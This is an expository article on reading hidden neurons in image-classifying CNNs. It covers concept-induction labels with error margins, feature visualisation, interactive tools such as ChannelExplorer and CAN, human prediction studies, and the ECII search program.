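# Visualising Hidden Neuron Activations with Error Margins

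## Hidden neurons and the problem of reading them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a scene, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are its hidden layers. Each hidden layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron produces one number for a given input. Engineers choose how many neurons a layer has, but training determines what each one responds to, without producing a description of it. A hidden neuron in a trained network might respond to crosswalks, to anything grey and striped, or to a mix of things with no common name.

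One way to describe a hidden neuron is to show the images that activate it, give it a name, and state how often it also activates when the named thing is absent. Abhilekha Dalal, Pascal Hitzler and colleagues at Kansas State University call that rate an error margin.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple function to the total. In many image networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input:

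activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose the three weights are 0.8, −1.5 and 0.4, and the bias is 0.1. One photograph gives the neuron inputs of 2, 1 and 0.5. The total is 1.6 − 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the activation is 0.4. A second photograph gives inputs of 2, 3 and 0.5. Only the middle input has changed, but because its weight is negative, the total drops to −2.6 and the activation is 0. A total of −0.01 would also have given 0, so when a ReLU neuron's activation is 0, we can't tell from it how far below zero the total was.

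Training adjusts the weights and biases over many labelled examples until the network's outputs are mostly right. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual design for images until recently, the early layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so one set can detect an edge wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these results. Near the end there is often a dense layer, in which every neuron receives all the numbers from the layer before, followed by an output layer with one score for each possible answer.

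### A classifier for ten kinds of scene

Most of the evidence about error margins comes from a single network, which sorts photographs into bathrooms, bedrooms, building facades, conference rooms, dining rooms, highways, kitchens, living rooms, skyscrapers and streets. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, took the photographs from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 images covering 365 scenes, in which annotators have marked the objects and their parts. They picked scene types with many images, including some that share objects. They trained the network on photographs labelled only with scene names, and used the object annotations only afterwards, to name its neurons.

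They fine-tuned six existing CNN designs on 6,187 images of 224 by 224 pixels, for at most 30 passes through the data, and stopped early if results no longer improved on the validation images (a portion not used to fit the weights). ResNet50V2 did best by far, classifying 87.60% of training images and 86.46% of validation images correctly. The other five scored between 26.56% and 53.57% on validation, although one reached 94.53% in training.

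Bergamin, reviewing a later journal version of the work, found it strange that only one design did well, especially with early stopping. The cause is probably the training runs rather than the designs. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the exercise on ten scene types from another collection, SUN2012. The best network there was InceptionV3, with 92.71% on validation, though the same design had reached only 51.43% on ADE20K. The ADE20K comparison is therefore a poor guide to which design suits scenes. This matters less for reading neurons, because the group only needed a network of reasonable accuracy, which it had.

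The researchers set out to name the 64 neurons in the dense layer just before the ResNet50V2 network's ten outputs. They chose this last hidden layer because early layers of a CNN respond to lines, stripes, textures and colours, while layers near the end respond to things like faces, boxes and roads. The names were to come from a hierarchy of about two million categories drawn from Wikipedia, linked to the images through the objects in them, so the method needed neurons that respond to objects.

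Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* that this choice is limiting, because the dense layer holds only part of what the network encodes, and whatever appears there is already a product of combinations made in earlier layers. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) provides some evidence on those earlier layers. The study examined four CNN designs at three depths, using small patches of farm and plant photographs and a vocabulary of measured visual properties such as edges and texture. On held-out images, it validated an average of 40.2% of the pairings between a neuron and a group of properties at the middle depth, against 12.0% at the deepest. This fits the original reasoning, since words for texture work best where neurons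 respond to textures. But the study did not try object names at those depths, so it does not show whether a label like "crosswalk" would also work halfway through a network.

Once the network was trained, the researchers passed 1,370 ADE20K images through it and recorded the activations of all 64 hidden neurons for each image. Fourteen neurons stayed at zero for every image, which left 50 to name.

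A neuron's number identifies it only within one trained copy of a network. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) studied an earlier training run of the same design. Their main example was neuron 5, for which they found words such as table, window and floor. In the later copy, neuron 5 is one of the fourteen neurons that never activate.

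### When a neuron counts as active

An activation of 4 may be high for one neuron and low for another, so it has to be compared with the same neuron's other activations. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) therefore set the thresholds above which a neuron counts as active as percentages of its highest recorded activation. Neuron 1 of the scene classifier had a maximum of 10.90, so its 80% threshold is 8.72 and its 20% threshold is 2.18. They used images at or above the upper threshold as examples of what activates the neuron, and images at or below the lower threshold as examples of what does not. The loosest threshold is zero, where any positive activation counts.

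The threshold behind a published figure needs checking. The same paper reports that 43 of 47 test photographs of crosswalks activated neuron 1 at 8.72 or more, and that the mean activation over all 47 was 4.17. Both cannot be true, since 43 values of at least 8.72 would put the mean at about 8 or higher. The 43 photographs seem to be those with any activation above zero. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, reprint some of the earlier paper's percentages, identical to the third decimal, in columns headed "above zero". The activation rates in the label tests make sense if they use this threshold, which is much less demanding than the text suggests.

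### What activates it, and what else does

Anyone who wants to use a labelled neuron needs to know whether the labelled concept activates it and what else does. A neuron labelled "sky" may activate on every photograph with sky in it, but if it also activates on rivers and skyscrapers with no sky in view, its activation is only weak evidence of sky. Most work on naming neurons had concentrated on the first question, as Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler complain, and they use error margins to try to answer the second.

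Four standard quantities help avoid confusion here. Suppose a neuron is labelled "crosswalk" and ten out of 100 photographs show a crosswalk. The counts are invented, but they give rates close to those of the real neuron 1.

| | Crosswalk in image | No crosswalk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Neuron not active | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

- **Recall** is the share of crosswalk images that activate the neuron: 9 of 10, or 90%.
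- The **false-positive rate** is the share of images without a crosswalk that activate it anyway: 27 of 90, or 30%.
- **Precision** is the share of the neuron's activations that occur on crosswalk images: 9 of 36, or 25%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all the images that show a crosswalk: 10 of 100, or 10%.

In the Kansas State papers, the concept assigned to a neuron is its target label. Images that show the concept are target images, and the rest are non-target images. Recall is called "target label activation" (TLA), and the false-positive rate is called "non-target label activation" (Non-TLA). These are also called the target rate and non-target rate.

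High recall alone is easy to achieve, because a neuron that activated on everything would have a recall of 100%. In the first round of tests on the scene classifier, neuron 29, labelled "lid, soap_dispenser", activated on 99.2% of its target images, and neuron 16, labelled "mountain, bushes", activated on 87.0%. But neuron 29 also activated on 78.6% of the non-target images, compared with 25.0% for neuron 16, so someone who sees neuron 16 active learns much more about the picture.

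The researchers expected this, since a network can spread information over several neurons, with no single one representing a lid or a soap dispenser. It doesn't mean that neuron 29 is faulty, but it does limit what anyone can learn from one neuron.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, and the papers switch between them. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler introduce the second question as one about precision and then measure the false-positive rate. A lower false-positive rate means higher precision only as long as recall and the base rate stay fixed. In the table, the neuron activates on 30% of the photographs without a crosswalk, which is its false-positive rate, but 75% of its activations are false alarms, so its precision is 25%. If 50 of the 100 photographs had shown a crosswalk, the same neuron would have activated on 45 of them and on 15 of the others. Recall and the false-positive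 rate would be unchanged, but precision would be 75%.

### Where the approach came from

The group borrowed its naming method, concept induction, from Semantic Web research, which uses it to find logical descriptions that fit one set of examples and exclude another. In the first paper on hidden neurons, in January 2023, the group studied only 29 frequently active neurons and tried several cut-offs for "active", including half the maximum. By August, the researchers had switched to the 80% and 20% levels, analysed the whole layer, and added a statistical test on new images. In 2024 they compared their labels with those from two other AI systems and published the error-margin analysis. *ConceptLens* (Dalal and Hitzler, 2024) then introduced a tool that shows users the margins. The 2026 journal article combines these papers.

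Almost all of that rests on one network and one collection of photographs. Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler acknowledge in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets* that the earlier demonstration was a single example. The SUN2012 study by Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler adds a second, in which 32 of 64 neurons had a label that held for at least 80% of newly collected target images, compared with 20 in the ADE20K network. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) retrained a network on SUN2012 and reran the whole procedure to compare photographs with AI-generated pictures. This time 25 neurons met the same standard. They call the differences slight and attribute them to retraining. A fall from 32 to 25 is not that slight, and it suggests that the number of nameable neurons depends partly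 on chance variation between training runs.

### One photograph through the steps

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a street corner to ConceptLens. The network turns the pixels into 64 activations, and neuron 1 has an activation of 5, a little under half its highest recorded value. Neuron 1 is already labelled "cross_walk" because, in concept induction, crosswalks best separated the images that activated it strongly from those that activated it barely or not at all. The researchers also tested the label on 186 new crosswalk pictures from Google Images, and 165 of them activated the neuron. They then calculated the share of pictures without a crosswalk that activated it at several thresholds, and these shares are its error margins. ConceptLens displays a bar chart of the concepts detected in the photograph, including the crosswalk with an error margin beside it.

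## Showing what activates a neuron with images and interactive displays

A label such as "crosswalk" sums up thousands of activations in one word, and the obvious way to check it is with pictures. Software can find the photographs that activate a neuron most, synthesise a picture that activates it even more, mark where in a photograph the neuron responds, or plot a whole layer at once. Since 2020, researchers have been testing whether these displays help people predict what a neuron will do, and have found them less helpful than they look.

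### The most activating photographs

The simplest display shows the images that activate a neuron most. The software passes a large collection of images through a trained network, records the neuron's activation for each one, and shows the top few, usually nine. Some displays also show the nine images with the lowest activations. These are less informative when the activations are recorded after a ReLU, because every image that leaves the neuron inactive ties at zero, so the choice of the bottom nine is arbitrary.

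A neuron in a dense layer gives one number per image, so images can be ranked by that number directly. In a convolutional layer, each set of weights produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, and most of the studies below treat a channel as a single neuron. Ranking images then requires reducing the grid to one number. Taking the average favours images that a pattern fills from edge to edge, while taking the maximum favours images with one strong instance of it, so the same channel can have different top nine images under each rule.

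### Pictures synthesised from noise

Activation maximisation leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the pixels of an image instead. It looks for the image x* that gives the highest value of a simple total:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The software usually starts from random noise. It calculates the gradient, meaning how much the total would change with a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the total. It repeats this step many times, with η as the step size:

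x ← x + η∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)]

The viewer sees only the final picture, which may show something like a dog's eye or a patch of feathers, often in odd colours.

The penalty, or regulariser, strongly affects that picture. For example, the inputs of the earlier three-input neuron, with weights of 0.8, −1.5 and 0.4, could be pixels. Without a penalty, this neuron has no best image, because its activation keeps growing as the first and third pixels rise and the second falls. If R(x) is the sum of the squared pixels and λ is 0.5, the best image is (0.8, −1.5, 0.4), a copy of the weights, and halving λ doubles every value.

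In a deep network, gradient ascent without a regulariser tends to find noisy patterns that activate the neuron strongly but mean nothing to a viewer. Designers therefore penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps to favour patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ask whether the attractive results still show what the network responds to. The question is fair because the images reflect the designer's idea of what pictures should look like as well as the neuron's response.

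*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) explains an apparent advantage of synthesised images over photographs. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually show dogs' faces too, so a viewer may not be able to tell from nine photographs which of the two activates the neuron. A synthesised image could show the eye alone.

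### Maps of where a neuron responds

A channel already contains a rough map, because each number in its grid belongs to a position in the picture. Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2026), in *ChannelExplorer*, give a typical recipe for displaying it. Their software scales the grid using the highest and lowest values found anywhere in the layer, enlarges it to the size of the photograph, converts the numbers to colours, and blends the result with the photograph:

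displayed pixel = 0.6 × map colour + 0.4 × photograph

All channels in a layer share the same scale, so a viewer can compare them. But a channel with generally low values looks faint even where its response peaks.

This method doesn't work for the scene classifier's 64 neurons, because they sit in a dense layer and have no grid. For these neurons, the software has to hide parts of the photograph and measure how the activation changes. RISE, a common way to do this, hides random parts many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the activation high. Bright areas of the resulting map show which parts of the photograph tend to keep the neuron active when they are visible.

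### Plotting a whole layer

The scene classifier's last hidden layer turns each photograph into a list of 64 numbers. A projection places the photographs on a two-dimensional scatterplot, typically with one colour per class of image, so that photographs with similar lists end up close together. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the two directions along which the lists vary most. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) preserves the distances between all pairs of lists as closely as possible. The newer methods t-SNE and UMAP mainly keep near neighbours together, and usually produce neat clumps.

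A flat plot can't preserve all the distances among lists of 64 numbers. Zaman and colleagues show a point that lies far from the rest of its class in the plot, although clustering the original numbers puts it in the same group as the others. Their software outlines such groups to warn the viewer, and lets users rerun the projection from a different random start to see which patterns persist. They are inconsistent about which methods reflect the overall arrangement of the data. In the main text they name MDS, which is the standard view, but in one caption they name t-SNE and UMAP instead.

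### ChannelExplorer

Zaman and colleagues combined several of these displays in ChannelExplorer, a browser-based tool for finding where a network fails to separate one class of image from another. The user picks some classes, and the software chooses a few images from each by clustering their activation patterns and taking one image per cluster. It then draws the network as a diagram with a box for each layer. The user can open a box to see a scatterplot of the images, a table of how similar they are, and a heatmap of the channels.

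For the similarity table, the software lists the most active channels for each image and compares the lists. The score is the Jaccard similarity:

J = channels on both lists ÷ channels on either list

If two photographs have 20 channels each on their lists and share 12, there are 28 different channels, and the score is 12/28, or 0.43. High scores between two classes suggest that the layer responds to them similarly. The heatmap has a row for each channel and a column for each image, with the channels that best separate the classes at the top. Clicking on a cell shows the channel's map over the photograph. By default, all three views use absolute values from before the ReLU, so a strongly negative total counts as a strong response, even though a ReLU would turn it into zero.

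The tool can reveal real problems. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the scatterplot for the class "tiger cat" showed a separate cluster of tiger pictures. The class "ox" split into musk oxen and bulls.

The user evaluation is weaker. The abstract mentions expert users, but the participants were nine graduate students who had taken a course in deep learning. Each spent an hour with 25 images from five classes. All nine picked white sharks and tiger sharks as the most easily confused pair, and they traced confusion between images to a similar range of layers. They also picked out channels that seemed unhelpful, all from the bottom half of the heatmap, and removing these left the network's performance unchanged. But the researchers had removed up to 74% of the channels in the same layer, starting from the least useful, with almost no loss. Since the tool had already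 sorted the channels, nearly any choice from the bottom half would have given the same result. The study did not compare the tool with another, and most tasks had no single right answer. The results show that participants read the displays in similar ways, but not that they read them correctly.

### CAN

With ChannelExplorer, users must work out for themselves what a channel responds to. *CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), short for "concept-aligned neurons", first labels neurons with words, then uses those words to compare two networks. It needs a set of images, one layer from each network, a hierarchy of concepts, and a score for how well each concept matches each neuron. The hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and the scores come from CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method for naming neurons.

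The left side of the screen shows the tree of concepts, with bars showing the share of each network's neurons that match each concept. The right side has a UMAP plot in which every dot is a neuron, coloured by network and placed near neurons with similar concept scores. Clicking on "snorkel" enlarges the dots of neurons that match it. Dragging across a group of dots brings up each neuron's words and the photographs that activate it most.

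Li and colleagues tried this on two networks of the same design, one trained on 550 classes of artificial objects and the other on 450 classes of natural ones. Both had neurons in an underwater region of the plot. The photographs showed that the first network's neurons there responded to snorkels and oxygen masks, and the second's to anemone fish and sea slugs. A single similarity score for the two networks would not have shown this difference. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) criticise single scores for the same reason, and also compare networks by the visual concepts they share and those unique to one of them.

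CAN can produce odd words, such as "Tyson", "Leo" or "Bailey" for some neurons that respond to dogs, probably because people caption photographs with their pets' names. A less visible problem is that the cut-off for a match is calibrated only on the very top of each neuron's range. It comes from an earlier user study in which people judged whether a neuron's word fitted its ten most activating images.

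To evaluate CAN, the researchers interviewed three people at their own institute, one of whom had less than a year's experience of machine learning. All three found the interface intuitive, but they disagreed about how useful the concept hierarchy was. The researchers did not measure whether the participants drew correct conclusions about any neuron. Unlike ConceptLens, CAN does not show error margins.

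### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

Having people predict a neuron's response to an image they haven't seen is a stricter test of a display than asking whether they find it intuitive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on interpreting networks, defines the utility of an explanation as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it. The subtraction matters because people can often beat chance with no explanation.

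Borowski and colleagues ran the first such test on hidden layers, using GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Participants saw example images that produced very high or very low activation in a channel. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the channel strongly. In the main experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time with photographs as examples, 82% with synthesised images, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no examples. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than novices. Accuracy with a single example image was only 73% for a photograph and 65% for a synthesised image.

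The 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues tested the supposed advantage of synthesised images in showing what causes a channel to activate. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two versions, each with a square covering a different place. Participants had to choose the version that activated the channel more. The study used 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of the main conditions. Those who saw no example images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because people can guess that covering a dog matters more than covering the sky. Synthesised images raised this to 67% (68% in the abstract), while photographs and other kinds of example raised it to between 66% and 67%. The seven-point gain from synthesised images was small, and they had no real advantage over the other examples, even in a task designed to test their supposed strength. *Sparks of Explainability*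 (2025) later used the same kind of task to test a newer synthesis method, MACO, though on neurons in the output layer, where each neuron stands for a known class.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether the much larger networks built since GoogLeNet have clearer neurons. They used the two-photograph task on 767 neurons from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for every network.

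These percentages now look too generous. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran the task on two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which should have told people almost nothing. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out an answer without knowing what the neuron responded to. Correcting for these baselines reverses the order of the two networks. ResNet-50's 83% in the 2023 study is 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32's 80% is about 26 points above.

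Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They tested features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, rather than individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracted the features. Participants saw a synthesised picture, nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, and heatmaps of those photographs. In one task they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a response, and in the other they described what the examples had in common. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people, for features from six vision transformers, a newer design than the CNN.

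The clicking score runs from 0 to 100, and chance is 50. A transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four "foundation models", trained on broader data or without labels for use in many tasks, scored between 71 and 79.7. One of these, DINOv2, had the lowest clicking score of all six networks and the least agreement between people's descriptions, yet people were most confident in their descriptions for it. This mismatch is a good reason to discount interviews in which users call a display intuitive.

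Scores of 70 or 80 show that people learn something from these displays. But each trial used a photograph in which the feature was among the three most important for the network's prediction, and participants only had to say where the feature was, never whether it would respond to the photograph at all. Someone who sees a neuron activate and wants to know if there is a crosswalk in the picture needs evidence about how well people can judge whether a feature will respond.

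### What the top nine images leave out

In a collection of 50,000 images, the nine that activate a neuron most are the top 0.018%. The neuron may also activate on thousands of others, which may not resemble those nine. Borowski and colleagues raised this concern about synthesised images too, because an image of what activates a neuron most can miss features that activate it at 70% of the maximum.

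Suppose a neuron with a maximum activation of 10 sees 10,000 photographs, of which 500 show a crosswalk. The counts are invented.

| Activation | Photographs | With a crosswalk | Share with a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 8 to 9 | 41 | 31 | 76% |
| 5 to 8 | 350 | 110 | 31% |
| 2 to 5 | 800 | 130 | 16% |
| Above 0 and up to 2 | 1,300 | 120 | 9% |
| 0 | 7,500 | 100 | 1% |

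A display of one neuron's top nine photographs shows nine crosswalks, but the neuron seems to respond to pale stripes on a dark background. Crosswalks happen to be the boldest example in the collection, so any sensible viewer of the display would call this a crosswalk neuron. Of the 1,150 photographs with activations between 2 and 8, only 240 show a crosswalk. The other 79% might show fences, piano keys, striped shirts and window blinds. Across all 2,500 photographs that activate the neuron, the label "crosswalk" has a precision of 16%.

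The label is somewhat informative, since crosswalks are over three times as common among the activating photographs as in the whole collection. But the top nine photographs don't reveal the difference between 100% and 16%. Scores that rate how clearly a neuron's example images share a theme, such as the one in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), don't reveal it either if they use only the top examples.

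The 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues suggests that real neurons have this problem. They repeated the two-photograph task for two networks, keeping the same extreme examples but asking about less extreme photographs. They first used photographs at the 99th percentile, which still activate the neuron more than 99% of the others do. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Neurons that were easy to read in the original task weren't reliably easy to read in these harder versions.

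The harder questions would be unfair if a neuron's very strong responses formed a separate group with its own meaning. The researchers checked for this and found that activations tailed off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. They concluded that the extreme and less extreme photographs should involve similar behaviour. I don't think a smooth tail shows that much, because the counts in the table also fall smoothly as activation rises, while the share of crosswalks goes from 9% to 100%. But this is a further reason not to rely on the top nine, since the theme can change without affecting the shape of the distribution of activations.

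Concept induction has a milder form of the same weakness, because it doesn't use images between the Kansas State group's 20% and 80% thresholds to choose a neuron's name. For the neuron in the table, it would base the name on the 50 photographs at 8 or above, 40 of which show crosswalks, and ignore most of the stripes.

### Do synthesised images reflect ordinary behaviour?

Another doubt about synthesised images is that the network may process them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on the output neurons of a version of GoogLeNet, whose meanings are known. If a synthesised "cat" picture shows what the cat neuron responds to, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

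The researchers measured the similarity between activations in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Synthesised images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a synthesised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were.

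The mismatch between synthesised images and photographs extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues accept that early layers, which respond to colour and texture, will show a mismatch, because a synthesised cat is bound to differ from a photograph in both. The result comes from one network and one method of synthesis, so it's better evidence against trusting such pictures by default than against every possible version of them.

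The paper also makes a mathematical argument. Activation maximisation finds the highest point of a function, which is very little help in predicting the function's value elsewhere. If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, someone who predicts 5 for every image will never be wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no prediction method based only on the images with the highest and lowest activations, and their values, can guarantee a smaller maximum error. Such a method can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require strong prior knowledge about the function, such as a tight limit on how fast it can change.

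This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be far from it. The 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues found, even after some discount for guessing by elimination, suggests that synthesised images carry information about extreme photographs. The near-chance results at the 99th percentile suggest that this information doesn't extend far beyond those extremes. A similar argument applies to the top-ranked photographs, since they too show only what activates a neuron most strongly.

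The main defence of synthesised images predates this critique. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues, who popularised the technique, called it one of the most promising ways to make networks interpretable, but said in the same article that "by itself" it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. They later recommended combining it with photographs from the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues agree with that advice and don't dispute that the synthesised images are useful. They recommend using the images to form ideas about what a neuron does, and using something else to confirm those ideas.

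## Naming a neuron by logical inference

The Kansas State group uses a program to name neurons. A person who names a neuron by looking at its top nine photographs can't fully retrace how they chose the name, and where one person says "crosswalk", another might say "stripes". The program works from lists of the objects in each photograph rather than from the pixels. It uses concept induction, the method borrowed from Semantic Web research, to find a description that fits the images that activate a neuron strongly but not those that barely activate it.

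### What the program looks for

Concept induction starts from positive examples, which form the set P, and negative examples, which form the set N. It also needs a knowledge base K, which holds statements about the examples and about the world in general. The output is a class expression E, a formal description such as "contains a crosswalk", that meets two conditions:

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P

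K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". K entails E(p) if E(p) must be true whenever all the statements in K are true. The crossed-out symbol means that E(n) doesn't follow from K.

*Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues) gives the example of a neuron that activates for cars, trucks and motorcycles but not for bicycles or pedestrians. If K includes the statements that cars, trucks and motorcycles are motor vehicles, then "motor vehicle" meets both conditions, even if no photograph was labelled with those words and counting labels would therefore have missed it.

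The condition on N requires only that K not entail that the label applies, which is weaker than requiring K to entail that it doesn't apply. If annotators overlooked a crosswalk in a photograph, K doesn't entail that the photograph contains one, so concept induction treats it as a photograph without a crosswalk. Such an oversight makes "crosswalk" look like a better label than it is if the photograph is in N, and a worse one if it is in P.

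With real photographs, often no expression separates the two sets perfectly. The program then returns the expressions that come closest, each with a score.

### Description logic and "mountain, bushes"

The statements in K and the resulting expressions are written in a description logic, a formal language for describing things, the classes they belong to and the relations between them. OWL, the standard language for this kind of knowledge on the web, builds on description logics. *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (2022) gives the usual definition of concept induction, in which the knowledge base has two parts. The ABox holds facts about individual things, such as that photograph 1 contains object A and that object A is a mountain. The TBox holds general statements about classes.

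The scene classifier's knowledge base, K, needs only one kind of general statement, that one class is a subclass of another. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) defines class A as a subclass of class B if every instance of A must also be an instance of B. For example, guitarists are a subclass of musicians. If K includes the statement that every mountain is a landform, and photograph 1 contains a mountain, then photograph 1 also contains a landform.

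Neuron 16 of the scene classifier has the label "mountain, bushes". The comma stands for a conjunction, which description logic writes with the symbol ⊓:

mountain ⊓ bushes

This is equivalent to mountain(x) ∧ bushes(x) in ordinary logical notation, where ∧ means "and". For the label to make sense, x has to be a photograph that shows both a mountain and bushes. If x were an object, the label could not apply to anything, because no object is both a mountain and a bush.

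The program's raw output doesn't make this distinction clearly. For neuron 5 of their earlier network, Dalal and colleagues printed the 50 best expressions, and the tenth, slightly simplified, is:

∃imageContains.(Ceiling ⊓ Table)

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so this strictly describes a photograph containing at least one thing that is both a ceiling and a table. The researchers read such expressions as describing two objects in the same picture. The later results suggest that their data allowed this reading, since the label "flooring, fluorescent_tube" fits every image in P for neuron 28.

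### From activations to a ranked list

The researchers started with 7,557 photographs of the ten scene types and used 5,500 for training and 687 for validation. They named the neurons using activations recorded on the remaining 1,370. For each neuron, they put images at or above its 80% threshold in P and those at or below its 20% threshold in N.

They then built the knowledge base from the ADE20K annotations. For each photograph, they kept only the names of the objects in it. They dropped the objects' outlines and the information about which objects were parts of others, so a mug on a distant shelf counts as much as a refrigerator that fills half the frame. They also left out the scene names, so a photograph labelled "kitchen" is linked to the hierarchy only through its stove, sink and cupboards.

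The software then matches these object names to the hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia-derived categories. It compares names by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. The researchers accepted only a distance of 0, which means identical spelling. For example, one photograph has "door" among its annotated objects, which links it to the category "door".

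The search program is ECII, short for "Efficient Concept Induction from Instances". Its code repository, *ECII*, also lists functions for merging several knowledge bases and for reducing one to the entities of interest. The researchers used the merging function to combine the photographs' object lists with the Wikipedia hierarchy. They then ran ECII on each neuron's P and N and took the top-ranked expression as the neuron's target label.

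### What ECII gives up for speed

DL-Learner, the older program for this job, starts with a candidate expression, generates variations on it, tests them all, keeps the best and repeats. Each test calls a reasoner, a separate program that works out what follows from a knowledge base. An earlier task with ADE20K photographs needed thousands of runs, and a single run could take over two hours.

*Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) describes ECII, which calls the reasoner only once. That call produces a list of the classes each object belongs to, and ECII tests every candidate against this stored list with simple set operations. To test "mountain ⊓ bushes", it needs only the overlap between two sets. ECII assembles its candidates directly from parts instead of refining a candidate step by step, although the tutorial by Dalal and colleagues describes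 it as using refinement. By default, it tries combinations of up to three classes, keeps the 50 best, joins those with "or", and keeps the best of the results. Ties go to the shorter expression.

ECII can therefore miss a solution that exists. It also restricts how complicated an expression can be, and its quick test doesn't always agree with a full reasoner. Sarker and Hitzler compared the two programs on several problems and measured the accuracy of the results with a full reasoner. Size is the number of logical statements in the knowledge base.

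| Problem | Size | DL-Learner: time | DL-Learner: accuracy | ECII: time | ECII: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 273 | 0.01 s | 1.000 | 0.05 s | 1.000 |
| Moral Reasoner | 4,666 | 0.1 s | 1.000 | 5.5 s | 0.785 |
| ADE20K, smallest | 4,714 | 577 s | 0.926 | 2 s | 0.416 |
| ADE20K, medium | 7,300 | 983 s | 1.000 | 21 s | 0.673 |
| ADE20K, larger | 12,193 | 4,500 s (time limit) | 0.375 | 51 s | 0.937 |

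ECII was slower than DL-Learner on the first two problems and no more accurate on either. On the Moral Reasoner problem, DL-Learner found the one-word answer "guilty", while one of ECII's answers was a complicated set of alternatives about careless people and unknown plans. ECII was far faster on the two smaller ADE20K problems, but much less accurate. It clearly won only on the larger one, because DL-Learner had found nothing more specific than "contains something" after 75 minutes.

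ECII probably loses less accuracy when it names neurons than the low scores suggest. The knowledge bases in the comparison contained richer logical statements, and Sarker and Hitzler attribute the poor result on the Moral Reasoner problem to a large number of "either this or that" statements. The Wikipedia hierarchy has only subclass links, so the stored list of classes should be enough to decide whether a photograph fits a plain conjunction, and the quick test should agree with a full reasoner. ECII's search is still incomplete, but DL-Learner was not a practical alternative with two million classes.

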